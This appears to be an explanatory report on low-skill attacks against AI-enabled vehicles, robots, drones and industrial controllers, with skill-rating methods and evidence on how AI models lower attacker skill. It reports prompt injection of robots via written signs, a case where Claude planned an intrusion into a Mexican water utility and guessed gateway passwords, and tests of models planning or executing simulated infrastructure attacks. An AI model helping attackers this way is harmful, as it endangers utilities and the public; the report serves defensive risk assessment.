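# Low-skill attacks on AI-enabled vehicles, drones, robots and industrial controllers, and how to defend against them

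## What a low-skill attack on an AI-enabled machine is

A cyber-physical system is a machine or plant in which computers read sensors and drive physical equipment. Cars, drones, warehouse robots and waterworks are examples. Such a system is AI-enabled if it uses a learned model to interpret sensor data, make decisions or command the equipment. A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by an engineer. A low-skill attack is one that someone without specialist training can carry out with ordinary equipment and published methods. It may stop the machine, mislead it, or put it under an unauthorised person's control.

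### Sensing, deciding and acting

Nearly all of these machines run on the same loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes its three parts. A sensor measures some physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller works out a command from that value and a target, called the set point. An actuator, such as a valve, a breaker or a motor, carries out the command. The sensor then measures the result and the loop starts again, after a few milliseconds in some systems and a few minutes in others. An attacker can therefore move a valve without touching it, by falsifying the measurement, changing the set point or sending their own command.

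A driverless taxi relies on learned models for most of the loop from sensing to action. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part of the company's model combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a picture of the objects around the car. Another part, a vision-language model, takes images and text, answers in text, and handles rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is burning ahead but the lane is clear, it can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. A third part predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car. The full models are too big to run on board, so Waymo installs smaller ones trained to imitate them.

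A separate layer in the car then checks each path. Waymo says this check is possible partly because the model produces an explicit list of objects and road features to test the path against. If a fooled camera causes an object to be left off the list, a check that depends on the list may miss that object too.

The water plant at Hwaseong in South Korea has a slower control loop and uses learned models at a different point in it. *AI Water Treatment Plant*, a page by K-water, the public company that runs the plant, describes four steps: sensors measure the quantity and quality of the water, the plant's control system collects the data, a model trained on about three years of records computes control values, and the AI switches equipment such as pumps on and off. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes how the plant doses coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles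 clump together and settle. Software sorts the incoming water into one of ten types by its temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity. Regression models then predict the right dose, the plant injects it automatically, and the system corrects the dose as new readings arrive. Other models set the chlorine rate and the opening of the inlet valves. The models make predictions every one to five minutes. Previously, an operator ran a laboratory test, consulted a reference table and set the dose by hand, and responding to a sudden change in the water took more than half an hour. Shin lists 43 plants in the programme.

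In the car, learned models do the seeing as well as the deciding. At Hwaseong ordinary meters do the sensing for the dosing system, and the learned part begins with the choice of dose. A misleading picture is no use against a model that takes in four numbers from a meter. (K-water also has cameras with learned models that watch for fire and trespassers, but fooling one of those would hide an intruder without changing the water.)

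Plants like this one run on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical processes, as opposed to the office IT that handles documents and email. The main device in OT is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs pumps, valves, breakers and other equipment. Staff watch the process and change set points through an operator screen, called a human-machine interface. Some hazardous processes also have a safety system, often independent of the ordinary controls, that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold.

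OT is harder to secure than an office network. NIST explains that many older systems lack encryption or password protection and have no spare computing power to add them, and that an operator may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead to install an update. These systems were once isolated and ran on specialised hardware, but they now use standard networks that connect them to the office and often to the outside world.

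A fooled model can do more in a plant when it controls equipment directly than when a person decides whether to act on its output. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in six other countries, describes how models are used at each level of a plant. Some modern PLCs run small predictive models, for instance to spot anomalies or hold a known safe state. At higher levels, models mostly warn operators of failing equipment or recommend a course of action, and large language models typically run on the business network. The models at Hwaseong have more direct control than those in most of these examples, because they set the dose themselves.

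### The ways in

Every attack needs a point where the loop accepts outside input. Networks offer the longest reach, because an attacker in another country can try any controller reachable from the public internet. The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems, many with small staffs. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* (2026) explains that a remote link lets one employee watch a distant pump or a vendor diagnose a fault without driving there. Some owners do not know about all their links. A CISA warning quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* (2026) mentions cellular modems that vendors or contractors had installed and that may not appear in anyone's records.

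An attacker who uses radio signals usually has to be closer to the machine. Drones and vehicles get their position from satellites by radio, and sometimes receive commands by radio from a handset. Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine, while jamming means drowning out the genuine signal with noise. Attackers can also use keys and online accounts, and may not need to forge anything, because a car opens for anyone with a working key and a fleet's control page accepts commands from anyone who logs in.

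A machine that steers by its sensors depends on how its surroundings appear to them. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (Yu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) points out that sensors sit between the machine and its surroundings, which exposes them to both physical and digital interference. Someone can alter an object in a camera's view, or disturb the sensor itself with sound or light. Actuators take no direct input from their surroundings, so attackers mostly reach them through false commands. The paper treats disturbed sensors and attacked networks as threats to the same feedback loop, but distinguishes them because traditional network defences do little against a false physical signal.

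Robots that use language models can also be attacked through the instructions they read or hear. In a prompt injection, an outsider places text in the model's input, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. If the robot has a camera, the outsider can do this with a written sign.

Finally, an attacker can use the service in an ordinary way. A person can stop a driverless car by standing in front of it, because it is designed to stop. A customer can order cars with no intention of riding in them, and the service will send them as designed. Neither case involves a failed component or a software flaw that could be patched.

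### Three roles for AI

The phrase "AI attack" covers three situations that call for different defences. In one, the attacker fools the AI itself. A camera model fails to report a pedestrian, or a robot obeys a sign that a stranger wrote, even though every computer involved is running exactly the software its owner installed. A false cloudiness reading at Hwaseong is one borderline case. It would mislead the dosing model, but it would also have misled an operator using a reference table, so the weakness is in the meter rather than the model.

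An attack can also bypass the AI in a machine. For example, an attacker could lock staff out of a dosing pump's controller without knowing that the machine used an AI model. CISA and its partners say more generally that AI systems still have traditional security risks, so they still need access control, auditing and encryption, and that they also face additional risks such as prompt injection.

In the remaining case, the attacker uses AI against a target that may contain none. Tom's Hardware's *US authorities say Siemens controllers used for water and other infrastructure* reports an August 2026 warning from US agencies that attackers were searching the internet for exposed PLCs and working out ways into them from public information with the help of AI tools. The warning alone does not show how much such tools help a beginner.

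The roles can combine. A person might ask a chatbot how to reach the controllers of a plant that uses learned models. The attacker would then be using AI but bypassing the plant's own models. It still helps to separate the roles because they need different defences. Retraining a camera model to handle altered road signs and replacing a default password solve different problems, so neither can substitute for the other.

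### Incidents in machines without AI

Many of the best-known incidents hit equipment with no reported AI in it. The largest recent group began in late July 2026, when attackers targeted internet-facing PLCs at American water utilities. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes incidents reported by utilities in at least seven states. The attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, which locked staff out of their own equipment. Reported effects included flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July* gives a wider count, which covers attempts as well as successes. Some utilities told customers to boil their water. In Minnesota, where attackers targeted at least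 30 systems, officials said the water remained safe to drink.

These cases are relevant to AI-enabled plants because the learned model is added to the control system and replaces little of it. K-water's models still depend on networked sensors, a central control system and equipment that carries out commands. An attacker who takes over that equipment gets the same result whether a person or a model chose the dose.

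The FBI and EPA found that the harm to each utility depended partly on what the controller did and partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI can lose the skill of running equipment by hand. An attack that disables the controllers could therefore do more harm at a plant where a model manages dosing, because fewer staff may be able to take over.

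### A simple method need not mean a simple attacker

"Low-skill" describes the attack, regardless of who carried it out. In May 2025, CISA's *Unsophisticated Cyber Actor(s) Targeting Operational Technology* warned of "basic and elementary intrusion techniques" against energy and transport systems, and added that poor security could let these techniques cause disruption or even physical damage. Its title also calls the attackers unsophisticated. *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, published by the FBI, CISA and NSA in December 2025, judges attacks by politically motivated hackers to be less sophisticated and less damaging than those by the more advanced groups that security services track. It describes the hackers getting in through poorly secured remote-desktop connections that faced the internet.

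The July 2026 attacks are harder to classify. Bill Wright, head of government affairs at the technology company Everpure, told MeriTalk that exposed controllers and default passwords may have been enough. Press reports cited officials who suspected Iranian hackers, but the US government had not publicly named anyone. If those officials are right, state-backed attackers may have chosen a method that an amateur could have used. That choice would make sense, because simple methods require few resources and reveal little about who used them.

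The distinction affects what an incident can prove. A simple attack by a well-funded group shows that the system could be breached by simple means, but not that a lone beginner would have found the weakness, picked a target that mattered or known what to do once inside. Knowing what to do inside takes process knowledge, which means understanding the physical process well enough to tell which change would cause harm. *Intelligent Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (Sá, Prado and colleagues, 2024) describes a qualitative trend, which it does not measure, of attacks growing more sophisticated while the knowledge an attacker needs has often fallen. It also notes that interfering with a target without knowledge of it has unpredictable results, from no effect to behaviour the attacker never intended. For example, locking staff out of a pump controller takes no knowledge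 of water treatment, but whether this causes a flood depends largely on the pump.

### A forecast from 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) said, before most of the machines in question were built, that there were "few obstacles at present to a moderately talented attacker" who wanted to cause large amounts of physical harm. The report drew on a 2017 workshop at Oxford and considered technology that existed then or seemed plausible within five years. Its claim covered both the direct use of AI, as in an armed autonomous drone, and the subversion of other people's AI-enabled systems.

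Their main reason was that attacks cost less than defences. Hardware, software and skills were spreading quickly around the world, and anyone could download open-source code for navigation or face detection. Physical defences were expensive and had to be in place wherever an attack might come. No central provider could protect everybody at once, as large internet companies do when they filter spam. Regulation and defensive research were lagging, so Brundage and colleagues expected the gap between attack and defence to grow in the near term.

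For subversion, they pointed to the poor security of internet-connected devices, some evidence that people trust mobile robots too readily, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a learned model err. They gave the example of a stop sign image with a few pixels changed, which a person would still recognize but a car might mistake for something else. They also worried that robots running identical models could all fail in response to the same stimulus. The water attacks of 2026 involved a simpler version of this problem, since the FBI and EPA noticed that outside contractors had given several victims similar network setups, which could let one method work against many targets.

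Brundage and colleagues did see some advantages for defenders. Armies and police forces would still have more resources than attackers, and a few manufacturers dominated the drone market, so regulators could in principle require those firms to harden their products.

The evidence for the forecast was uneven. The real attacks it cited, by groups such as ISIS and Hamas, involved drones that people flew by hand, so they provide little evidence about taking over someone else's AI-enabled machine. The forecast did not define "moderately talented", and a formal rating of skill would have made the claim easier to check. The 2026 incidents fit the part about insecure connected devices, but the reports describe ordinary controllers and no large physical harm. Stronger evidence would be cases in which people of modest skill subverted AI-enabled machines and caused injury or serious damage.

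## Rating how much skill an attack needs

Assessors can replace a phrase like "moderately talented" with a rating from either of two standards. IEC 62443, for industrial control systems, has four levels of protection, each corresponding to a kind of attacker that the system should withstand. A plant owner can use these levels to decide how much protection to buy. ISO/SAE 21434, for road vehicles, includes a method for judging a particular attack by giving it points for the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment it needs.

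### The security levels of IEC 62443

| Level | What the system should withstand | Attacker's resources | Attacker's skills | Attacker's motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations | – | – | – |
| 2 | Intentional attack by simple means | Few | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Intentional attack by sophisticated means | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
| 4 | Intentional attack by sophisticated means | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High |

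*Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) gives the wording for levels 2 to 4. In *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026), level 1 covers human error and acts without malice, and level 4 covers nation-states that can exploit flaws nobody else knows about.

Level 2 is the closest match for a low-skill attack. Its "simple means" correspond to ordinary equipment and published methods, and its "generic skills" to an attacker with no training in industrial control. According to the documentation for PLCnext, an industrial controller platform, any internet user with generic skills might carry out such an attack. Level 1 is too weak because it deals with carelessness. CISO2CISO's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) notes that level 1 features are often generic and are not designed to stop deliberate attacks.

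The levels fit attackers' motivation less well. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* lists hacktivists under level 3, yet US agencies found politically motivated hackers using the simple method of getting into control systems through poorly secured remote connections. The table has no row for a determined attacker with generic skills. Level 2 describes the techniques that defences against such an attacker must stop, but the owner should expect many more attempts than "low motivation" suggests.

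A plant's owner can set a different level for each of the standard's seven groups of requirements, which include authentication, integrity, confidentiality and availability. A waterworks might choose level 2 for logging in to a pump controller and level 1 for keeping its pressure readings secret. Another part of the standard lists the requirements for each level. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) counts 41 of them at level 1 and finds that railway safety standards already cover more than half. A railway signalling system with a good safety record may therefore meet much of level 1 and still be unprepared for a deliberate attack.

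### The points method of ISO/SAE 21434

Carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434 for threat analysis and risk assessment. They rate how feasible an attack is, rate its impact separately, and combine the two into a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard leaves the choice of feasibility method open, but an annex gives example values for an approach based on attack potential, meaning the effort an attack demands. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce them:

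| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to a month 4; up to six months 17; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

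The assessor adds the five scores, and a lower total means an easier attack. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Published copies of the scale differ. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives 10 points instead of 17 for an attack that takes up to six months, which can change the feasibility band.

Elapsed time is the time it takes to find the weakness, develop the attack and use it. Knowledge of the target means information about its design, from public manuals to files that only a few employees can open. The window of opportunity reflects how much access the attacker needs and how hard that access is to get.

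Expertise is harder to define. A layman knows little compared with a professional. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives a practical test for telling proficient attackers from experts. An expert can invent or adapt an attack, whereas a proficient attacker can only adjust a tool's settings as its manual describes.

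A low-skill attack in the strict sense scores 0 for expertise, knowledge and equipment, so its total depends only on time and access. An attack on an internet-facing controller with a default password would score close to 0 on all five factors. However, a high feasibility rating does not always mean that an attack needs little skill. An attack that takes an expert a week, using public information, specialised equipment and unlimited access, scores 11, which is also in the high band.

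Most attacks have several steps, and the score must cover all of them, so an attack needs an expert if any step does. If several routes lead to the same harm, the standard suggests using the easiest route's rating. In a plant, locking staff out and causing a chosen effect take very different amounts of process knowledge, so an assessor should score them as separate attacks.

The annex also describes two quicker methods, but neither suits machines that strangers can touch. One is based only on whether the attacker works over a network, nearby, locally or by physical contact, and it rates anything physical as very low feasibility. The other uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale for software flaws, and Breier and Hou show that its formula also puts every physical attack in the lowest band. Both methods would rate a passer-by pressing the emergency stop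 on a delivery robot as barely feasible, while the points method gives the same attack a score of about 1, which means it is easy.

### A worked example

In an invented example, technicians can stop a pavement delivery robot through a short-range radio service, but a mistake in the login check lets strangers stop it too. An expert finds the mistake after four months of work, using specialised radio equipment and a manual that the maker gives only to repair firms. The expert publishes the method before the maker has fixed the flaw, and someone else later packages the method as a phone app.

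| Factor | At discovery | After publication | After packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) | 0 (layman) |
| Knowledge of the target | 3 (restricted) | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 1 (easy) | 1 (easy) | 1 (easy) |
| Equipment | 4 (specialised) | 4 (specialised) | 0 (standard) |
| **Total** | **31** | **9** | **1** |
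| **Feasibility** | **Very low** | **High** | **High** |

Publication lowers the total by 22 points, 16 of them from elapsed time. The app lowers it by another 8 points but leaves the band unchanged, even though an untrained person can now carry out the attack for the first time. The band alone doesn't show that change, so the record should include the five separate scores.

The window of opportunity stays the same throughout, because the robot still drives past strangers every day. If the maker moved the service to a socket behind a locked panel, access would become difficult and the packaged attack would score 10, still in the high-feasibility band. Only elapsed time can move an attack out of that band by itself. The other factors reach at most 8, 9, 10 and 11 points, so they have to be combined. If the socket also required a secret key that was different for each robot and that an attacker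 could not extract from another robot, the total would be 21 and the feasibility low.

Breier and Hou find similar variation in the scores for a real technique, in which an attacker disturbs a chip with an electromagnetic pulse while the chip checks its software. The first attacker to work out the technique scores 27 points. Someone repeating it scores 11 with their own vehicle, 15 with a repair workshop's access, and 21 as a stranger who would have to remove and refit the part unnoticed. The technique can therefore fall into any of the four bands, depending on which attacker the assessor assumes.

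### How ratings go stale

In the delivery robot example, the rating of 31 was correct when the attack was discovered but badly wrong after it was published. Smartcard evaluators reduce this problem by scoring discovery and repetition separately and adding the results. ENISA's rules assume that a different person repeats the attack from a step-by-step script. Work that takes between an hour and a day scores 1 point for discovery but 3 for repetition, so the scale gives more weight to obstacles that every later attacker faces. After a date set by the certification authorities, evaluators stop counting the effort of developing a new type of attack when they rate its use on other products.

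ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction. Breier and Hou therefore recommend rating a hardware attack from the start by what a follower would need, unless there is evidence that each new unit requires the full preparation again. They reason that a vehicle may stay on the road for well over a decade, so a method has plenty of time to spread. ENISA acknowledges that assuming attackers fully share their methods is a worst case, because rival criminal groups may keep a profitable method to themselves. The assumption is still sensible for low-skill attacks, which by definition rely on methods that have already spread.

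A rating can also become outdated because someone finds an easier way to get the same result. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) compares two attacks on a simulated lane-keeping system. One needed the maker's confidential design data and scored 21 (low feasibility). The other used recordings of the vehicle's ordinary network traffic and scored 8 (high feasibility). Both pushed the car about the same distance out of its lane. An owner who had relied on the secrecy of the design would have had to raise the feasibility rating by two bands, although the car had not changed.

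Equipment also gets cheaper. Breier and Hou report that devices for disturbing a chip's power supply now start at tens of dollars, and electromagnetic versions at a few hundred. They still count both as specialised, at 4 points, partly because the underlying evaluation standard puts comparable tools in that category. Because the points depend on the type of equipment, a steep fall in price may leave the score unchanged while many more people can afford the attack.

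The values in the standard's annex are only examples, and according to *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023), most car companies already use their own adaptations. *PSP Framework* (2023) therefore overstates the constraint when it attributes misleading results to fixed weights that cannot be tuned. However, when companies adapt the values, their ratings may no longer be comparable with each other.

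### How far assessors agree

Practitioners have complained about inconsistent ratings since the standard came into use. Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) drew on their first months of applying it at a parts supplier. *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* lists the difficulty of rating feasibility realistically and consistently among the standard's limitations. Breier and Hou note that this group singled out the window of opportunity as a factor that analysts interpret very differently. In *WOLVES*, Kamtam, Lu and colleagues propose estimating that factor by simulation instead of expert judgement.

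The best numbers on how well analysts agree come from CVSS, which requires similar judgements about access and difficulty, because Breier and Hou did not measure agreement. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023). The participants disagreed about common types of flaw, including whether an attacker could exploit them over a network. When 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again nine months later, 68% changed their severity ratings. The properties of the scoring system explained errors better than the assessors' experience did. About 30% of the participants had never read the CVSS documentation.

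Security training makes people more confident in scoring software flaws, but only up to a point. In *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), 73 people scored 30 flaws. Computer science students had low confidence in 64% of their scores. Security students and professionals were confident in about half of theirs, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

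Assessors agree more when they work from the same facts. The clearest example is *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of a system that lets AI agents make payments. Eight people rated 25 threats using a fixed scoring guide, a fixed description of the system and two practice examples. They matched the original assessor's severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. The guide had already settled many of the assumptions that assessors usually argue about, so the result does not show that they would agree if they had only the machine to work from. It does suggest recording the assumed attacker, access and system configuration before anyone assigns points. Pooling opinions can also help. *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013) found that 39 security experts individually ranked attack routes very differently, but that combining their answers gave a more consistent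 ranking.

Ratings are even more open to disagreement when a machine uses learned models. *SoK* (2024) applies the five factors to attacks on vehicle cameras, but Breier and Hou warn that feasibility needs a separate interpretation for attacks that deceive sensors. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) adapts the factors to assistants built on language models and adds a criterion for how much the victim must do. Its knowledge scale runs in the opposite direction, giving 3 points if the attacker needs only public information and 0 if they need to know how the assistant works inside. Assessors cannot compare totals across these schemes.

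### A low score and the damage done

The points measure only the effort an attack takes. In the simulations by ud din and Ahmed, several attacks scored just 1 point. One moved the car less than 20 centimetres off course, without taking it out of its lane, while another moved it more than 60 metres. The impact rating has to capture that difference, and an owner needs both ratings before [weighing feasibility against loss and cost].

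The standard calculation also leaves out whether an attack would be detected. Five of the simulated attacks received the maximum risk value, 5, although alarms detected four of them at high rates and almost never detected the fifth. To separate them, the paper multiplies the feasibility and impact terms by the share of the attack that the best alarm misses. The fifth attack then scores 4.91, while the others score between 1.00 and 2.35. This adjustment is useful only if an alarm leads to a response in time. If a car is leaving its lane, a warning that arrives after several seconds may be too late.

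### Accounting for help from AI

A chatbot that explains a published method, or writes the missing code, could lower the scores for both expertise and time. In *Cybersecurity Keynote*, a talk at a workshop on vehicle standards, Sonalker (2023) considered the five factors for an attacker with AI assistance and called for continuous monitoring of AI's maturity. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) goes further, suggesting that with so many exploits and language models available, attacker knowledge may no longer be an obstacle worth scoring, and resources may matter more. That is plausible where the whole method is public, but less so where the attacker needs process knowledge of a particular plant, which may not be written down anywhere a model could have learned it.

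Another proposal keeps the attacker's skill in the calculation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides an attack into steps and estimates how often a given type of attacker would succeed at each with AI help. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses this method to estimate expected yearly losses in several scenarios, first without advanced AI, then with the best models of the time, and then with more capable ones. The best models of the time raised the estimated loss in nearly all scenarios but lowered it in two, and the size of the increase did not clearly depend on the attacker's skill. Language models supplied estimates for the study, using prompts that set the date at June 2025, so the figures are forecasts and need updating.

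An assessor can use the basic idea without building a full model by scoring an attack twice, once for a person working alone and once for the same person with an AI assistant. If a factor's score differs between the two, the assessor should give a reason, preferably a test in which people of the relevant skill attempted that step of the attack.

### When to rate again

UN Regulation 155, which governs the approval of new vehicle types, requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current. Grimm and colleagues found ISO/SAE 21434 vague about how to do this. They call for an update whenever the manufacturer develops a software or hardware change, and a check after each newly found vulnerability or incident. If a new weakness lies on a known attack route, the assessors revise that route's rating. Otherwise, they missed a threat and have to add it. An incident can also show that the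 estimated impact was wrong.

For hardware attacks, Breier and Hou would reopen a decision when the design or the list of likely attackers changes, when the product gains a new secret key or security check, or when someone publishes an attack on the same family of components. For low-skill attacks, the most important triggers are a published attack, even on another company's product; a new packaged tool; a sharp fall in equipment prices; and an AI model that can complete a step that used to need an expert. No one is obliged to tell the owner about any of these, so it is worth setting a review date as well.

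Each review should begin with the written reasons for the previous scores. Without them, a new total may reflect a change of mind rather than a change in the threat, as the repeat survey by Wunder and colleagues suggests. For example, if an attack was rated "expert, because no public method exists", the reviewer can check whether that is still true.

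## Judging how far AI models lower the skill needed

Damaging a waterworks remotely takes three kinds of skill. Network intrusion means getting past logins and firewalls and moving between computers. Equipment handling means recognising an industrial controller and knowing how to send it commands. Process knowledge means knowing which command would cause harm. An AI model may help with some of these but not others. For example, it might write a program that can open any valve in a plant but be unable to identify which one would cause harm if opened.

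The best way to measure AI's effect would be to compare beginners with and without a model's help. None of the incidents and tests below includes that comparison. They involve either professional researchers or attackers of unknown skill, so judging the model's effect requires checking how much those people contributed themselves.

### The Monterrey water utility

The most detailed evidence from a real attack comes from the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area of Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to help examine the intrusion at the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the company's analysis of more than 350 items, most of them AI-written malicious scripts.

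The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and correct the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and write up the results in Spanish. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* quotes OpenAI as confirming that the attacker used GPT-4.1 for analysis and summaries. OpenAI banned the accounts involved.

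After getting into the utility's office network in January 2026, the attacker told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway. Such gateways pass data between a plant's control systems and its office network, and let staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems and had given Claude no background on them, Claude recognised the gateway as a possible route into the plant's control systems and rated it a valuable target. It noticed that the login page required only a password, studied the vendor's documentation, and compiled likely passwords from factory defaults and details about the utility.

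None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the OT another way. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* attributes the failure to decent password practice at the utility. If so, an ordinary precaution stopped an attack for which a leading AI model had done most of the planning and supplied most of the tools.

Claude did much of the network intrusion. Its main tool had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, all built on publicly known techniques. A separate program for controlling hijacked computers went from a basic version to a professional one within two days. Dragos estimates that AI reduced days or weeks of tool-building to hours. Claude also supplied a little knowledge of industrial equipment by working out what the gateway was and why it mattered. The attacker never reached a controller, so the case doesn't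 show whether Claude could have supplied process knowledge.

Dragos has not observed AI disrupting infrastructure autonomously in real attacks, and it found that current models give attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. Its main conclusion from the case is that AI makes OT more visible to intruders already inside the office network. Dragos sells software for monitoring industrial networks, so it has a commercial reason to recommend detection as well as prevention, but no commercial reason to play down what attackers can do with AI.

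The attacker's skill is hard to judge. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker had meaningful industrial knowledge, but someone who had broken into several government organisations may have known a good deal about networks. The case therefore shows a model filling a gap in an intruder's knowledge of OT, but not that a complete beginner could have got as far.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

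In August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers had used AI to write scripts for exploiting known weaknesses in poorly protected industrial controllers. The scripts were disguised as ordinary monitoring tools and could read and change data in a controller's memory. Most of the targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

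The agencies say that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build working tools of this kind. They give no figures to support this and don't compare the attackers' work with what the same people could do before. The scripts relied on free, open-source software for communicating with Siemens controllers, so some of the necessary equipment expertise was already available to anyone who could program. AI helped the attackers combine that software with public information about weaknesses, and revise the code quickly.

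The advisory does not establish that the attacks had physical effects. It lists disrupted processes, damaged equipment and interference with safety systems only as things that unauthorised access could cause. The agencies report that attackers read and changed controller data, possibly for reconnaissance or testing, or to prepare a later attack, but they do not report that an AI-written script stopped a pump or damaged a machine. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026) also notes that nobody has publicly attributed the recent disruption at American water utilities, or a four-day shutdown at a British gas-turbine plant, to AI.

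It is also unclear how much expertise these attackers already had. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that suspected Iranian hackers have long studied industrial controllers. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers might once have needed to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it successfully. If a model spares an experienced group that work, the group can attack more kinds of equipment. That is a serious change, but it does not mean that a beginner could attack any of it.

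Some attackers don't need AI to handle the equipment. According to Help Net Security, a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has been getting into exposed controllers since at least March 2026 with the manufacturer's own configuration software. When a controller accepts such a connection from anyone, handling it takes little skill, with or without an AI model. The agencies' first priority is therefore to find these controllers and take them off the internet.

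### Planning an attack on paper

The security company Frenos tested whether AI models could plan an attack, without asking them to carry it out. *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, from the Italian news site Key4biz, explains that researchers told each of ten models about a target, the access the attacker already had, the actions available and the goal. The model had to arrange the actions into a workable sequence, and the researchers checked in a simulator whether the sequence would reach the goal. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the test covered 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs.

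| Models | Complete plans that worked |
|---|---|
| Three strongest frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The best of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, outscored three of the six models that Frenos classed as frontier. Frenos has not named any of the models, so others cannot easily check the results.

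A good plan is a long way from a successful attack. The researchers had supplied the target, the initial access and the list of possible actions, which a real attacker would have to find. They had also chosen the goal, so the models didn't have to work out what would do the most damage. Some plans left out necessary steps or assumed privileges the attacker didn't have. Key4biz points out that a competent person could catch such mistakes, but a beginner is least likely to notice them.

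The tests may also understate what the models can do. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said that the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that better supporting software could have given the models more of an advantage (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). Frenos sells simulated attacks to industrial operators, so it has an interest in how people read its results. In a press release, it offered a free one-day assessment to help prepare for attackers with the newest models (Frenos, 2026).

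### Simulated industrial networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had models attack simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. One range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model could not complete this range. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

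A newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports results on a simulated corporate network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. The earlier version completed that attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6. Both improvements came within a few weeks, between versions of the same model, so an owner who waits for a new product name before reassessing the threat may miss a large improvement.

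These results are evidence that a model can combine network intrusion with some equipment handling, without a person directing each step. However, AISI's networks were small and had no active defenders. The model started with network access and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore doesn't know how well the model would do against a well-defended system. But many small utilities are not well defended, and the controllers attacked in July 2026 were directly reachable from the internet.

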